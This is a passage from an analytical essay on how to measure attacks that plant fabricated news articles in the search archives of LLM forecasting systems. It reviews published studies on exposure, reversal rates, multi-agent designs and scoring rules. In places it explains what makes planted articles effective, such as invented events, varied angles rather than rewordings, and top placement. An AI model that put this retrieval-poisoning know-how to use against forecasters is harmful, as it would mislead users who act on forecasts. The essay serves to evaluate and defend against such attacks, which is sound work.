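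A placebo is useful only if it is neutral, but the example Lu and Zhang print for the Tether question makes insolvency seem more likely. It reports invented subpoenas from two regulators and an invented shortfall of nearly $1 billion in the company's reserves. Subtracting the effect of such an article removes part of the effect the test is meant to measure, so the 44 points may be too low. We can't tell from one example out of 2,500 how common this problem was.

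The instruction to balance the two sides may be part of the cause. A neutral article needs a likelihood ratio of 1, and an article that gives equal space to both outcomes of a very unlikely event fails that standard because it presents the event as a realistic possibility. A tester could ask independent readers which outcome each placebo favors and discard any that favor one. The November study did a similar check on its attack articles for market questions, using a separate model to judge their direction.

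### A genuine article in the same position

Real news can also serve as a control. *One Fabrication Is Enough* put a genuine article where the fabricated one would have gone in 57 further stock questions and 90 further market questions. The article came from the same period, but the search had not returned it. Because a genuine article has no attacker behind it, the researchers counted changed decisions in either direction instead of reversals. On market questions, a changed decision is a move to the other side of 50%.

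| | Stock questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine article | 22% | 17% |
| Fabricated article | 64% | 52% |

On stock questions, the fabricated article also moved the typical forecast by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.2 for the genuine one. The researchers attribute about a third of the attack's effect to the presence of a new document. That share may be too high, because their figures for the genuine article include noise. Re-running the stock questions with no new article changed 18% of decisions, and 7% of market decisions changed when the fabricated article was in the archive but not retrieved. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but the genuine articles seem to have raised the share of changed decisions by only a few percentage points on stock questions and about ten on market questions.

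The comparison makes it very unlikely that just any recent article in that position would have had the same effect as the fabricated one. It can't show that models give more weight to fake news than to real news, because the articles differed in more than their truth. The fabricated article was written for the exact question, and on stock questions the researchers approved it only if it moved another model's forecast in the attacker's direction. The genuine article was one the search had left out, and nobody had selected it for strength. It was also up to two weeks old, and the stock prompts included current market data, which may already have reflected the news. For all these reasons, a sound forecaster would have moved less in response to the genuine article.

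A fairer control would use two articles of equal strength. If the fabricated report describes a large fine against a company, the genuine one should describe a fine of similar size against a similar company, and the forecaster should read it as of the day the news broke. If both articles shifted the forecast equally, the model would be responding to the fake as it does to real news, and the tester could then check whether it overreacts to both.

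## Measuring whether a planted article is found and how far it is followed

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, two of the forecasters faced the same attack on stock questions, and each reversed 33% of the forecasts that had opposed the attacker. The simpler one, which searches once, found the planted article in only 17% of runs, so most of its reversals were random variation. The other, the ten-agent system modelled on AIA Forecaster, found it in 88% of runs, and most of its reversals came from the article. A builder can't tell from the reversal rate alone whether the search missed the article or the model read it and usually kept its forecast.

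An attack test needs to measure exposure and effect. Exposure is the share of runs in which the planted article appears in the text the model reads. Effect is how far the forecast moves in those runs.

### Exposure with a single search

Exposure differs greatly between the two main studies. In Lu and Zhang's tests, the search returned the planted articles for 84% of question-article pairs. Each question had five planted articles, so at least 84% of questions must have had one or more in their results. The relevance filter didn't reduce exposure. On its scale of 1 to 6, the planted articles averaged 5.8 and the genuine ones 3.4, because the planted articles, unlike most news, were written for the question.

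The five single-search systems in *One Fabrication Is Enough* found the one planted article far less often on stock questions.

| Search method | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Match by meaning | 2% |
| Three queries written by the model, results merged | 4% |
| Alternate searching and reasoning | 3% |
| Match by meaning, then discard passages graded incorrect | 3% |
| Hybrid: match by meaning and by keyword, then re-rank | 15% |

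The hybrid method is common in business software. The researchers think its keyword matching and re-ranking favour an article written about exactly the right company and event. The method's exposure also ranged from 7% in one two-week news archive to 29% in another. The choice of language model made no clear difference.

The second method in the table resembles the pipeline that Lu and Zhang tested, but its exposure was 4%, compared with 84% in their test. Part of the gap may arise because Lu and Zhang's search returned 20 articles for the filter to choose from, while the November systems read only five passages. But Lu and Zhang's planted articles had an average best rank of 3.4, so many would still have ranked in the top five. Archive size can't explain the gap, because exposure was higher in the archive with 17.4 million articles than in those with about 3,000 passages.

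The number of genuine texts that match the question equally well probably matters more than the total number of texts. The small archives held financial news from the same two weeks, so a planted story about a company had to compete with other passages about that company. On 19 questions about whether a price would be above a certain level, the hybrid search found the planted article in only 5% of runs, because many genuine price reports ranked above it. When the researchers placed the article in the context themselves, it reversed 88% of opposing forecasts. A single combined rate would have hidden that almost all of the protection came from the search rather than the forecasters' judgment.

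### Exposure when many agents search

On stock questions, the two multi-agent systems, the AIA design and the Grok design, found the planted article in 88% and 90% of runs, respectively. On market questions, the AIA design found it in 92% of runs, compared with 28% for a single hybrid search.

Their agents write many different queries, and an article that one query misses may rank highly for another. Other research agents are probably exposed in the same way. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that agents that send many related queries in one session repeatedly retrieve the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

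The 90% figure counts a run as exposed if any one of the ten agents, or any one of the Grok design's eight forecasts, had the article in its context, so a run in which one agent read it counts the same as a run in which all ten did. In the AIA design, the supervisor that reviews the agents' forecasts read the article in 78% of runs. A tester should report exposure for each component and the share of agents exposed in each run, because a single exposed agent can move an average only slightly.

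### How far models follow an article they have read

In the November study, the fabricated article reversed 82% of opposing forecasts on stock questions and 74% on market questions when it was placed first among the five passages the model read. Both rates were far above the control rates.

Lu and Zhang always left their articles for the search to find, so their rates combine exposure and effect. One article reversed 56% of the plain Qwen forecasts that had been below 50%. A rough estimate of the effect alone is possible, on the assumption that the search found a single article as often as it found the five, and that 12% of forecasts would have crossed by chance when it didn't:

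$$\frac{0.56 - 0.16 \times 0.12}{0.84} \approx 0.64$$

About 64% of forecasts would then have reversed when the model read the article. That is lower than in the November study, but the Qwen model could read up to ten articles instead of five, and the questions differed.

Smaller tests also put the planted text directly in front of the model, so they measure only its effect. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether fake web pages mislead AI agents in *FutureX*, a benchmark that scores agents on questions about future events. According to Lu and Zhang, the test covered five scenarios and gave the agents the fake page's address in the prompt. Five scenarios are enough to show that an agent can be misled, but too few to estimate how often.

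In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, on 489 questions. Their forecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model from Eternis, answers each question in a few words and gives a probability that the answer is right. The researchers added one misleading article to the prompt and used another language model to judge whether the forecaster's reasoning cited the article and accepted it. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of questions, adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%. These shares don't show how far the probabilities moved, so they can't be compared with a reversal rate.

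Despite the open citations, comparing forecasts with and without an article is a safer way to measure its influence than looking for it in the model's explanation. In the same study, Sarfati and colleagues removed one genuine article at a time, and 460 of 1,303 removals changed the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

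### Why models follow the article

The models in *One Fabrication Is Enough* had little basis for rejecting the planted article. The researchers showed four of them each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles but also 46% of the genuine passages. If one passage in five is fake, a flag therefore raises the chance that a passage is fake from 20% to only about 35%.

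When the researchers told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models did better and identified it 94% of the time. They evidently could compare the passages, but a working forecaster doesn't know in advance that one is fake.

In single-search systems, a judge model found that the fabricated event was the stated reason for 95% of the attacked forecasts, and that only 6% of the explanations questioned whether it had happened, even though every forecasting prompt included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and a request to weigh it critically. The study did not test prompts without the warning, so it may have helped a little.

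Lu and Zhang tested whether the named publisher matters by labelling the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in their archive. The average shift was 0.21 or 0.22 each time. They conclude that the forecasting model ignores where a report comes from, but the label may never have reached it. The model reads summaries of the articles, and the printed instructions for writing those summaries don't require the publisher's name. If the label was lost there, the fault lies in the pipeline, not in how the model judges sources.

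### Differences between models, subjects and time horizons

The 82% on stock questions pools three models. The range is wider when the other two are included.

| Model | Stock forecasts reversed | Market forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | Not tested |

Grok 4.20 looks exceptionally easy to move on stock questions, although it answered only 100 of the 183. It was no easier to move than the other models on market questions. A model's reversal rate on one type of question is therefore weak evidence of its rate on another.

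On market questions, the subject affected the reversal rate more than the choice of model did. The planted article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts on politics and 83% on economic releases, but 51% on sports. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The models may have a lot of information about the teams, or the planted articles on sports may have been weaker evidence.

Forecasts about the more distant future were harder to reverse. The researchers tested this on 37 stocks from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasters, using the same article for questions about the return after seven days and after thirty.

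| Forecaster | Reversed at 7 days | Reversed at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Single search, three models | 72% | 54% |
| Single search, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 48% |
| AIA design | 53% | 38% |
| Grok design | 95% | 39% |

With 37 stocks, the margins of error are mostly more than 10 points either way, but all four forecasters moved in the same direction. A month leaves more time for other news, so one report should count for less. Reversal could also be harder at 30 days because the clean forecasts were further from zero, and the rates alone can't separate these explanations.

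Lu and Zhang found a similar pattern across forecasting platforms. Five articles pushing towards "yes" reversed 74% of opposing forecasts on Polymarket questions and 79% on Manifold, compared with 58% on Metaculus. They point out that Metaculus questions look further ahead and have more detailed rules for deciding the outcome. Either feature could explain the lower rate, but the sample included only 57 Metaculus questions.

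### What averaging and supervision change

Taking the median of several forecasts gave no visible protection when every forecast drew on the planted article. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, the article reversed 82% of opposing stock forecasts from a system that takes the median of eight forecasts, which is the same as the overall rate for systems that forecast once.

Multi-agent systems resisted the planted article better than single-search systems. When the article was in every agent's first search result, it reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts in the AIA design and 60% in the Grok design, compared with 80% in single-search systems running the same three models on the same questions. Most of the protection came from reading more. Each agent had read about 22 passages, so the planted article was a much smaller part of its evidence than the one in five of a single-search system. The article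 changed 60% of decisions (up, down or too small to act on) in a single-search system, 39% for one AIA agent and 34% for the whole AIA system, so averaging ten agents added only about five points of protection.

Extra reading only helps if the model gives weight to the other passages. When the researchers ran both designs on Grok 4.20, the reversal rates rose to 96% and 93%, about the same as for a single Grok 4.20 forecast.

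Only the AIA supervisor regularly flagged a problem. In 29% of attacked runs, its explanation included a warning that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor can replace the agents' average only when its confidence is high, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. When the agents ran their own searches, it replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the fabricated article.

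### Combining exposure and effect

A tester can combine the two measurements to estimate how often an attack succeeds from start to finish. Let $E$ be the exposure, $R_1$ the reversal rate when the search finds the article and $R_0$ the rate when it doesn't:

$$\text{end-to-end reversal} = E \times R_1 + (1 - E) \times R_0$$

For the hybrid search on stock questions, $E$ is 15%, $R_1$ is 76% and $R_0$ is 20%:

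$$0.15 \times 76\% + 0.85 \times 20\% \approx 28\%$$

Most of this 28% is noise. If the article had no effect at all, 20% of opposing forecasts would still have reversed. The article's own contribution is the exposure times the difference between the two rates:

$$E \times (R_1 - R_0) = 0.15 \times 56 \approx 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The same search on market questions gives a similar total with a very different make-up.

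| | Stock questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 15% | 28% |
| Reversal with the article in the context | 76% | 74% |
| Reversal without it | 20% | 5% |
| End-to-end reversal | 28% | 24% |
| Added by the article | 8 points | 19 points |

The stock questions have the higher end-to-end rate, but the attack had more than twice as much effect on the market questions. The calculation assumes that forecasts would have been equally stable on questions where the search found the article and questions where it didn't. If the search mostly finds planted articles on subjects with little genuine news, where forecasts may also be less stable, the article's effect is somewhat smaller than these figures.

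The 74% in the market column also comes from runs in which the researchers placed the article in the context. For a system that searches once, this seems a safe substitute for letting the search find the article. On stock questions, the hybrid system reversed 78% of opposing forecasts when the researchers placed the article and 76% when the search found it.

For systems with many agents, it isn't safe to estimate the reversal rate by multiplying how often a run finds the article by how often forecasts reverse when every agent sees it. With the article in every agent's first search result, the Grok design running on Grok 4.20 reversed 93% of opposing stock forecasts. Its own searches found the article in 90% of runs, so multiplying the two predicts a reversal rate of at least 84%, but the observed rate was 41%. For the AIA design, the predicted rate was 48% and the observed rate was 33%. The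 likely reason is that a run counts as exposed even when only one or two agents have read the article, and the other agents' forecasts keep the average from moving much. On political questions, the predictions were accurate, at 75% against an observed 74% for the Grok design and 62% against 63% for the AIA design. Perhaps most agents found the article on those questions, but this can't be checked without the share of agents exposed in each run.

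### The number of planted articles

More planted articles had a large effect in one study and almost none in the other. These are Lu and Zhang's results for the plain Qwen forecaster, with every article pushing towards "yes":

| Planted articles | Opposing forecasts reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

The average shift only roughly doubled, from 0.13 with one article to 0.27 with ten. The additional articles still moved the forecast more than they should have, because all ten came from one attacker and were therefore close to one piece of evidence.

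*One Fabrication Is Enough* found that going from one article to eight raised exposure only from 21% to 28% and end-to-end reversal from 28% to 29%. The extra articles were rewordings of the original and competed with it for the same query. Four articles that covered the same event from different angles raised exposure from 25% to 59%. Lu and Zhang also varied the angle of their articles, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The number of planted articles in a study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much they differ.

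In the November study, adding more than one article to the context did not increase the share of forecasts reversed. On 83 stock questions where the clean forecast was large enough to act on and went against the direction the attacker wanted, 76% of forecasts reversed with either one or three articles. Counting only reversals can't show whether the two extra articles made the reversed forecasts more extreme.

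Lu and Zhang also broke down their five-article results by what the search had returned. The average shift was 0.26 when a planted article ranked first, 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was between 7th and 20th, and about zero when the search found none. When planted articles made up at least three quarters of what the forecaster kept, the shift reached 0.39. These comparisons don't prove that rank or share caused the larger shifts. Planted articles rank highest and fill most of the context on questions with little genuine coverage, where forecasts might be easier to shift anyway.

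### How strong the planted evidence is

A reversal rate means little without some idea of what the planted article claims. Lu and Zhang's most dramatic example asks whether Tether would become insolvent in 2025. Five planted articles raised plain Qwen's forecast from 0.15 to 0.95. This raised the odds from 0.18 to 19, so the five articles together had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 108.

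That may be a proportionate response to what the articles claimed. A forecaster that believed the bankruptcy report in Lu and Zhang's paper should end up near 0.95, so the example shows misplaced trust in the source.

The study's question about whether China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by June 30 is a better test of how a forecaster weighs partial evidence. The planted articles described a draft government directive, which might take effect too late or never. The forecast rose from 0.15 to 0.85, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 32. Whether that is too large a shift depends on how often such drafts become law before a deadline. Both examples come from the study's list of largest shifts, and the average shift in the same test was 0.215.

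The November study banned articles that stated the outcome and also kept price movements and forecasts out of its stock articles, so the model had to infer the direction. Adding an explicit conclusion to the stock articles raised the share of changed decisions by only 7 percentage points. Models drew the intended conclusion without help, so a rule against stating it does not make the evidence weak.

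Changing the underlying evidence made far more difference. The researchers altered one fact in each of 46 genuine articles so that it favoured the attacker's direction. When placed in the context, the altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, while articles about wholly invented events reversed 74% on a different set of questions. A second clean run had reversed 17% of stock forecasts, so the altered articles added about 15 percentage points and the invented ones about 57.

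The difference between the two rates mostly reflects the stronger evidence an attacker can supply by inventing an entire event. One changed figure in an otherwise accurate report is usually weaker evidence about a share price than an invented lawsuit or contract, so a sound forecaster would also adjust their forecast less. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean the models were more sceptical of the altered articles.

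To account for differences in the strength of the articles' evidence, a tester can have independent readers grade each article before the attack. Without seeing the model's forecast, the readers would estimate how likely the event would be if the article were true. That estimate is the highest forecast the article justifies, and grouping results by grade would show whether a forecaster exceeds it. Neither study did this, so the 56% for one of Lu and Zhang's articles and the 74% for one of the November study's market articles may reflect different strengths of evidence as much as different forecasters.

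### Telling a forecaster to respect base rates

Lu and Zhang's calibrated version of Qwen, which was instructed to give more weight to base rates, was no harder to move than the plain version. After subtracting the placebo's effect, five articles pushing towards "yes" shifted the calibrated version's forecasts by 0.22 and the plain version's by 0.18. One would expect the instruction to help, since a forecaster that starts from a low base rate and holds to it should need strong evidence to move far.

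The instruction may have failed because of its wording. It told the model that most such questions resolve "no" and that news coverage alone isn't evidence. It also told the model to be sceptical of speculative or single-source reports, and to move far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. A fabricated report of a bankruptcy filing appears to describe such a development, and five such articles don't look like a single source. A model could therefore follow the instruction and still forecast 0.95.

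This result doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the calibrated version also had a stricter relevance filter and kept at most five articles instead of ten. Lu and Zhang attribute the larger shift to the filter. It removed genuine articles at a higher rate than planted ones, leaving an average of 3.7 planted articles among up to five, compared with 4.1 among up to ten in the plain version. The difference in the planted share is probably smaller than those limits suggest. In another test, the plain version made one forecast for each article it kept and one with no article, for a total of about seven according to Lu and Zhang. That implies it kept about six articles, of which roughly two thirds would be planted, not far below the calibrated version's three quarters.

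The different starting points also complicate the comparison. The calibrated version's clean forecasts averaged 0.39 and the plain version's 0.49, so the calibrated version had more room to rise. Both net upward shifts covered a little over a third of the distance to 1. But the calibrated version also moved slightly further when the articles pushed towards "no", by 0.15 compared with 0.13, although it had less room to fall. The instruction certainly didn't produce a large improvement, but a tester would have to change the instruction and the filter separately to find out whether it helped a little or not at all.

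### Two fabrications that disagree

If two equally strong reports point in opposite directions, their likelihood ratios cancel, and a sound forecaster should end up near its clean forecast. *One Fabrication Is Enough* tested this on 41 stock questions by placing two fabricated articles in the context, one for each direction. The table gives the results for single-search systems. A forecast is small if it is below the smallest move a user would act on.

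| In the context | Forecasts in the first article's direction | Small forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No planted article | Not applicable | 68% |
| First article only | 86% | 30% |
| Opposing article only | 9% | 26% |
| Both, with the first article on top | 44% | 31% |
| Both, with the opposing article on top | 35% | 26% |

The two articles roughly cancelled each other in direction across the whole set, but individual forecasts usually followed one or the other. With both articles present, the typical forecast was 1.9 times as large as the clean one, and small forecasts were as rare as with one article. The disagreement was mentioned in 83% of the models' explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction.

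Swapping the order of two planted articles can reverse the direction of a forecast. A system using GLM-5.3 Flash had a clean forecast of +0.6% for the five-day return on Texas Instruments. The researchers added one article about a large supply contract and another about an antitrust lawsuit. With the contract first, the forecast was +4.0%, and with the lawsuit first it was −6.5%. The prompt did say that the most relevant passages came first, so the order carried a little information, but far too little to justify a swing of 10.5 percentage points. This was an extreme case. Across all the questions, moving an article to the top raised the share of forecasts that followed it by about 9 percentage points.

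The opposing articles offset each other somewhat more in the AIA design. Its forecasts followed the first article 79% of the time when that article was alone and 53% when the opposing one was also present. Small forecasts made up 61% of forecasts with both articles, compared with 54% with one article and 76% in clean runs. Different agents followed different articles, so their forecasts partly cancelled out when averaged.

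These results cover only stock returns, for which the model gives a single number and can't indicate that it has become less certain. A forecaster asked for a probability can hedge more easily, by staying near its initial estimate or moving towards 0.5. The researchers didn't test opposed articles on their market questions, so we don't know whether models would favour one article there too.

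## Scoring a shifted probability

A tester can score an attack in several ways from the clean and attacked forecasts for each question. Some scores measure how far the forecasts moved, some count changed decisions, and others compare the forecasts with what happened. The choice of score can change the conclusion about an attack. In one of Lu and Zhang's tests, planted articles reversed 65% of opposing forecasts but slightly improved the forecaster's Brier score.

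### Measuring the movement

Let $c$ be the clean forecast, $a$ the attacked forecast and $s$ the attacker's direction, which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The two basic measures of movement are:

$$\text{probability shift} = s\,(a - c)$$

$$\text{log-odds shift} = s\left(\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

The reversal rate ignores the size of the movement and counts crossings of 0.5:

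$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{\text{opposing forecasts that cross to the attacker's side}}{\text{all opposing forecasts}}$$

The table gives invented results for an attacker who wants "yes" on five questions.

| Clean | Attacked | Probability shift | Odds multiplied by | Log-odds shift | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 12 | 2.51 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 4.8 | 1.58 | No |
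| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 0.65 | No |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.98 | Already above 0.5 |

All five forecasts moved in the direction the attacker wanted, by an average of 0.176. Four of them could have reversed and one did, so the reversal rate is 25%. The forecast that reversed had the smallest change in odds of the five, a factor of only 1.5. The move from 0.02 to 0.20 multiplied the odds by 12 but doesn't count as a reversal.

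Forecasts that start on the attacker's side can't reverse in the attacker's favor, so *One Fabrication Is Enough* scores them separately. Its measure, called amplification, is the share of these forecasts that stay on that side after the attack, which was 92% to 98% on market questions. Despite the name, the measure includes forecasts that weaken, so a move from 0.60 to 0.51 counts as much as a move from 0.60 to 0.80. Most of these forecasts would also stay on the attacker's side without an attack, as 83% of the stock forecasts that started there did in a second clean run.

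The probability shift counts partial movement, and it can be read as the share of decisions that change. Suppose each user acts once the forecast passes some threshold, and users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A move from 0.10 to 0.35 then changes the decisions of the 25% of users whose thresholds lie between those values. Across the five questions, the average shift of 0.176 means that 17.6% of decisions change. The reversal rate describes only users with a threshold of 0.5.

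However, the average shift can be small even when individual forecasts move, because increases and decreases can cancel out. Lu and Zhang's placebo articles barely moved plain Qwen's average forecast, although many forecasts crossed 0.5 in each direction. The average absolute change, which ignores direction, would show this movement.

The possible size of a shift also depends on where the forecast starts. A forecast of 0.60 can rise by at most 0.40, while one of 0.02 can rise by 0.98. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) examined this problem by testing how the forecasts of seven models on 40 questions improved as the models read more evidence. Models whose first forecasts were closer to the truth improved less, with a correlation of −0.55 between starting point and improvement. The correlation was only −0.02 when Jenkins and Cardei compared improvement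 with the average of the first and last forecasts instead. They concluded that the original pattern came from measuring change against its own starting point. Seven models are too few to establish much, but the same arithmetic applies to attack tests.

One remedy is to divide the shift by the room available, which is $1-c$ for a push towards "yes" and $c$ for a push towards "no". By this measure, the move from 0.60 to 0.80 becomes the largest in the table, at 50%, and the move from 0.02 to 0.20 falls to 18%. The log-odds shift ranks these two moves in the opposite order. Both rankings are valid, because the share of available room measures how far the attacker moved the forecast towards certainty, while the log-odds shift measures how strongly the forecaster treated the evidence.

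The log-odds shift is hard to use near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the odds by 10, though few users would notice the difference, and a clean forecast of exactly 0 makes the shift infinite. Testers usually replace such forecasts with a small number, but the number they choose affects the result. If the attacked forecast is 0.20, replacing a clean forecast of 0 with 0.01 gives a log-odds shift of 3.2, and replacing it with 0.001 gives 5.5. A few questions like this can dominate an average. In the table, the move from 0.02 to 0.20 accounts for 41% of the total log-odds shift, so the median is a safer summary.

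Some forecasters also adjust their probabilities at the last step. The AIA design in *One Fabrication Is Enough* multiplies the log-odds of its market forecasts by about 1.73, which pushes them away from 0.5. A move from 0.30 to 0.45 would become one from 0.19 to 0.41, increasing the probability shift from 0.15 to 0.23. The adjustment doesn't affect the reversal rate because it can't change which side of 0.5 a forecast is on. A tester should score the final forecasts to measure the effect on users, but use the forecasts from before the adjustment to compare how models respond to an article.

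### Users who act at other thresholds

A change-of-decision score first converts each forecast into whatever a user would do with it, written $D$ here, and then counts the differences:

$$\text{changed decisions} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[D(a_i) \neq D(c_i)]$$

The score counts moves in either direction, including those against the attacker.

The result depends on the threshold. A user of the five invented forecasts who acts at 0.15 would change two decisions, on the questions that started at 0.02 and 0.10. A user who acts at 0.40 would change only the decision on the question that started at 0.30, and one who acts at 0.70 only the decision on the question that started at 0.60. *One Fabrication Is Enough* checked its own stock thresholds by halving and doubling them. With fabricated articles in the context, about 30% of forecasts were too small to act on at the original thresholds,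 compared with below 5% at half and about 67% at double. The comparison between one article and two opposing articles came out the same each time, but the shares mean little without the thresholds.

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a rational user should act at a threshold $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed event}}$$

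A threshold of 0.5 is right only when both mistakes are equally harmful. If failing to prepare for a flood costs a city four times as much as preparing needlessly, the city should prepare once the probability of a flood reaches 0.20. An attack that lowers the forecast from 0.30 to 0.10 could then do serious damage by stopping the city from preparing, even though both forecasts are below 0.5.

Scoring forecasts only by which side of 0.5 they fall on can also hide differences between ways of combining them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies several standard rules to a pair of forecasts, 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging them gives 0.55, and multiplying their odds gives 0.63. If the 0.8 came from an agent that had read a planted article and the 0.3 from one that hadn't, both rules would produce a reversal, but multiplying the odds would give the user a noticeably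 higher forecast.

For a bettor, the threshold is the market price. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 0.20, a "no" contract costs 0.80, and the winning contract pays 1. With a clean forecast of 0.10, the bettor buys "no". If 0.10 is the right probability, that contract is worth 0.90 on average, for an expected profit of 0.10. If an attack raises the forecast to 0.35, the bettor instead buys "yes" for 0.20. That contract is worth only 0.10 on average, so the bettor loses 0.10 on average, which is 0.20 worse than the clean bet. This attack would not add to the reversal rate, because both forecasts are below 0.5.

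More generally, if $q$ is the right probability and $m$ is the price of "yes", buying "yes" has an expected profit of $q-m$ and buying "no" has an expected profit of $m-q$. For a bettor whom the attack switches from "no" to "yes",

$$\text{expected cost of the attack} = 2\,(m - q)$$

The expected loss also depends on how bets are sized. Yang and colleagues have each model spend one dollar per market on whichever contract is better value according to its forecast. In this example, a dollar buys 1.25 "no" contracts, worth $1.125 on average, or five "yes" contracts, worth $0.50. The same attack therefore turns an expected gain of 12.5 cents into an expected loss of 50 cents. The loss is larger than the gain because a dollar buys more of the cheaper contract.

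A user's losses are the most concrete measure of harm but the hardest to compare between studies. If the price in the example were 0.34, the attacked bettor would still buy "yes" and lose an average of 0.24 per contract. At 0.36, the bettor would buy "no" with either forecast, so the attack would cost nothing. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object to trading profit as a measure of forecasting because it also reflects timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Profit and accuracy can also rank models differently. In Yang and colleagues' results, Grok 4 had a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.189 compared with 0.194) but a lower average return (86 cents per dollar compared with 91). The margins of error overlap, so these two rankings may not be stable.

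### What the Brier score adds

Once the outcome $o$ is known, a tester can calculate how much the attack changed the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier change} = (a - o)^2 - (c - o)^2$$

A positive change means a worse forecast. The tester can also estimate the expected change in advance, using a result that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prove for any forecast $f$ of an event with probability $q$:

$$\text{expected Brier score} = (f - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

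The last term is the same for every forecaster because it comes from the uncertainty of the event. If the clean forecast was right ($q = c$), the attack worsens the expected score by the square of the shift, $(a-c)^2$, which averages 0.033 over the five invented questions.

The square of the shift also equals a bettor's average loss from the attack, if the clean forecast was right. This assumes the bettor always buys one contract, either yes or no, at prices spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the attack moves the forecast from 0.10 to 0.35, the loss averages 0.0625 per contract across all prices, and is 0.20 at a price of 0.20.

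Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 0.5, can fail to reflect this harm at all. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a probability of 0.6. If one person forecasts 0.6 and another forecasts 1, both will be on the correct side 60% of the time. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40. An attack that pushed a forecast from 0.6 to 1 would therefore worsen the expected Brier score by 0.16 without changing the accuracy or the reversal rate.

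But clean forecasts are often wrong, and an attack can then push them towards the truth by accident. The general formula for the expected change is

$$(a - c)(a + c - 2q)$$

The attack improves the expected score whenever the right probability is closer to the attacked forecast than to the clean one. As *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out, the Brier score gives the same penalty for overestimating a probability as for underestimating it by the same amount. If the right probability is 0.40, an attack that moves the forecast 20 percentage points, from 0.30 to 0.50, doesn't change the expected score.

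The logarithmic score has the same limitation but puts more weight on forecasts near 0 and 1. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. If the clean forecasts in the table were right, moving from 0.02 to 0.20 would worsen the expected score by 0.15, and moving from 0.60 to 0.80 would worsen it by 0.10. The order reverses under the Brier score, which would worsen by 0.032 and 0.040. A tester concerned with rare events may prefer the logarithmic score, but a single forecast of 0 for an event that happens makes the average infinite.

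Luck also has a large effect on outcome-based scores. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the difference between two Brier scores on the same question has a variance of $4q(1-q)$ times the squared gap between the forecasts. Their sample-size formula assumes independent questions, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For attacks on correct forecasts of events with a 50% chance, it gives about 275 resolved questions to detect the rise in Brier score from a 0.15 shift and about 2,500 for a 0.05 shift. The shift itself doesn't depend on how events turn out, so a tester needs far fewer questions to measure it.

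### Attacks that leave accuracy the same or better

An attack on Lu and Zhang's calibrated forecaster improved its Brier score. Each test used five planted articles per question.

| Articles added | Average shift towards the target | Opposing forecasts reversed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.184 |
| Placebo | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.227 |
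| Towards "yes" | 0.290 | 77% | 0.432 |
| Towards "no" | 0.077 | 65% | 0.177 |
| Against the clean forecast | 0.346 | 73% | 0.372 |

The clean forecasts were much too high on average, so pushing them towards "no" brought them closer to the 15% base rate. The gain slightly outweighed the damage on questions that resolved "yes". Compared with the placebo run, the Brier score improved more, from 0.227 to 0.177. The plain version of Qwen shows the same pattern, improving from 0.250 to 0.217. A reader who saw only these scores might conclude that the attack towards "no" had failed, or even been a useful correction.

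Some individual forecasts got much worse even though the average improved. One question asked whether Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*. Plain Qwen's clean forecast was 0.95, and articles pushing towards "no" lowered it to 0.15. The answer was "yes", so the Brier score rose from 0.0025 to 0.72.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* reports that average accuracy on stock questions hardly changed under attack. The researchers also separated the questions by whether the article had pointed in the right direction.

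| Stock questions | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| Article's direction wrong (87) | 50% | 15% |
| Article's direction right (96) | 46% | 86% |

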